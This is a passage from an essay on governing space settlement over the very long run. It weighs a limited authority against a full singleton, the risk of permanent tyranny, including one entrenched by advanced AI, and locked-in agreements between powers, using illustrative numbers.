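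Owners could build something safer, but that would also waste light. If a dense swarm captures all of a star's light and a scattered one that can dodge attacks captures 60 percent, the threat of attack wastes 40 percent of the light even if nobody attacks. An authority that reliably prevented attacks could recover that light.

A defence advantage also gives no protection against someone who wants to destroy resources rather than take them. Greenblatt worries about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. He thinks there is perhaps a 40 percent chance that something like this can be caused deliberately. If so, a group with few resources might be able to do it, and preventing it could require policing everywhere. He thinks the loss could be comparable to that from locusts.

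Aviel Parrack, another commenter, used to take comfort in the idea that the universe probably favours defence. But strong defences also protect people who do terrible things. One reader of the talk pointed out that nobody could fight a just war to stop distant settlers who caused suffering on a huge scale. Any rules against causing such suffering would have to be in force before the settlers left.

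### A limited authority or a full singleton

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require strong limits on competition, at least from locusts. The limits could include a ban on creating locusts, or controls on settlement, population growth, new technology and weapons. He finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they couldn't overthrow him.

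An authority with so much control might become a tyranny, stagnate, or make everyone live the same way. It might also be incompetent and keep out anyone who could do better. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, fears that a global totalitarian state would be unusually stable, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its rulers could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them.

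A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested banning only locusts and letting everyone else live as they liked. Carlsmith agreed that this would make the problem easier if no other values had a dangerous advantage. But love of growth comes in degrees, so an authority would have to decide how much is too much, and it could then call any ambitious rival a locust.

A limited authority could avoid judging people's values by controlling only claims and force. It would record who owned each star and stop anyone from seizing another owner's stars, but let owners decide how to use their own. It would need more force than any owner. Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly on legitimate violence, so by his definition this authority would be a world government. It would probably also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but a much narrower one than a singleton that also decided what happened at every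 star.

The limited authority works more like catch shares than like a sole owner. If one of the many owners neglected its stars, only those would sit idle, and others could try ideas it had rejected. A locust could burn its own stars but not take anyone else's. Rivals might still race for claims, as settlers did for land titles, unless the authority assigned the claims early and by a rule nobody could influence.

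Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose uncontrolled competition would lose 20 percent of the future's value, and a limited authority would reduce this loss to 5 percent but might become a permanent tyranny that destroyed all value. Creating the authority would be worthwhile only if the chance of tyranny was below about 16 percent. If the chance was 5 percent, the authority would preserve about 90 percent of the value on average. A full singleton that prevented every loss from competition would then do better only if its own chance of becoming such a tyranny was below about 10 percent.

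Vacuum decay could remove much of this advantage. If any small group could use it to destroy everything, guarding borders would not be enough. The authority would also have to inspect what owners did at their own stars, which would make it more intrusive and easier to abuse.

Dictatorships have often been short-lived because rulers die and their successors want different things. Assadi points out that advanced AI could change this. AI systems need not age, people could copy them, and if a system's goals drifted, people might be able to restore an earlier version. A full singleton could use such systems to make its aims permanent. A limited authority would have fewer aims to make permanent, but it would still have all the force. Its promise to stay within its limits would be hard to enforce, like the promises of Olson's ruler.

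The power to remove a bad government matters a great deal because even a small yearly risk of tyranny adds up over very long periods. If a limited authority had a 0.01 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and the tyranny could never end, the chance of tyranny after 10,000 years would be 63 percent. If each tyranny instead had a 0.1 percent chance each year of giving way to limited government, people would live under tyranny only about 9 percent of the time in the long run.

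Agreements among equals can become permanent too. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses deals in which powers share the risk of falling behind. Suppose each of two powers has an even chance of ending up with 90 percent of all resources or 10 percent. If both dislike risk, they would rather agree now to have half each. Whichever got ahead would later want to escape the deal, so they have to bind themselves before they know who it will be. But they would then be bound even if the deal turned out to be a mistake, for example because they had misunderstood what was worth creating.

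Assadi suggests that agreements among several powers may be more promising to promote than a world government. An expiry date would let the powers correct a mistake in their agreement, but each would have a reason to rearm as the date approached. They could instead try to make permanent only a ban on seizing or destroying one another's stars, and renegotiate everything else while the ban still protected them.
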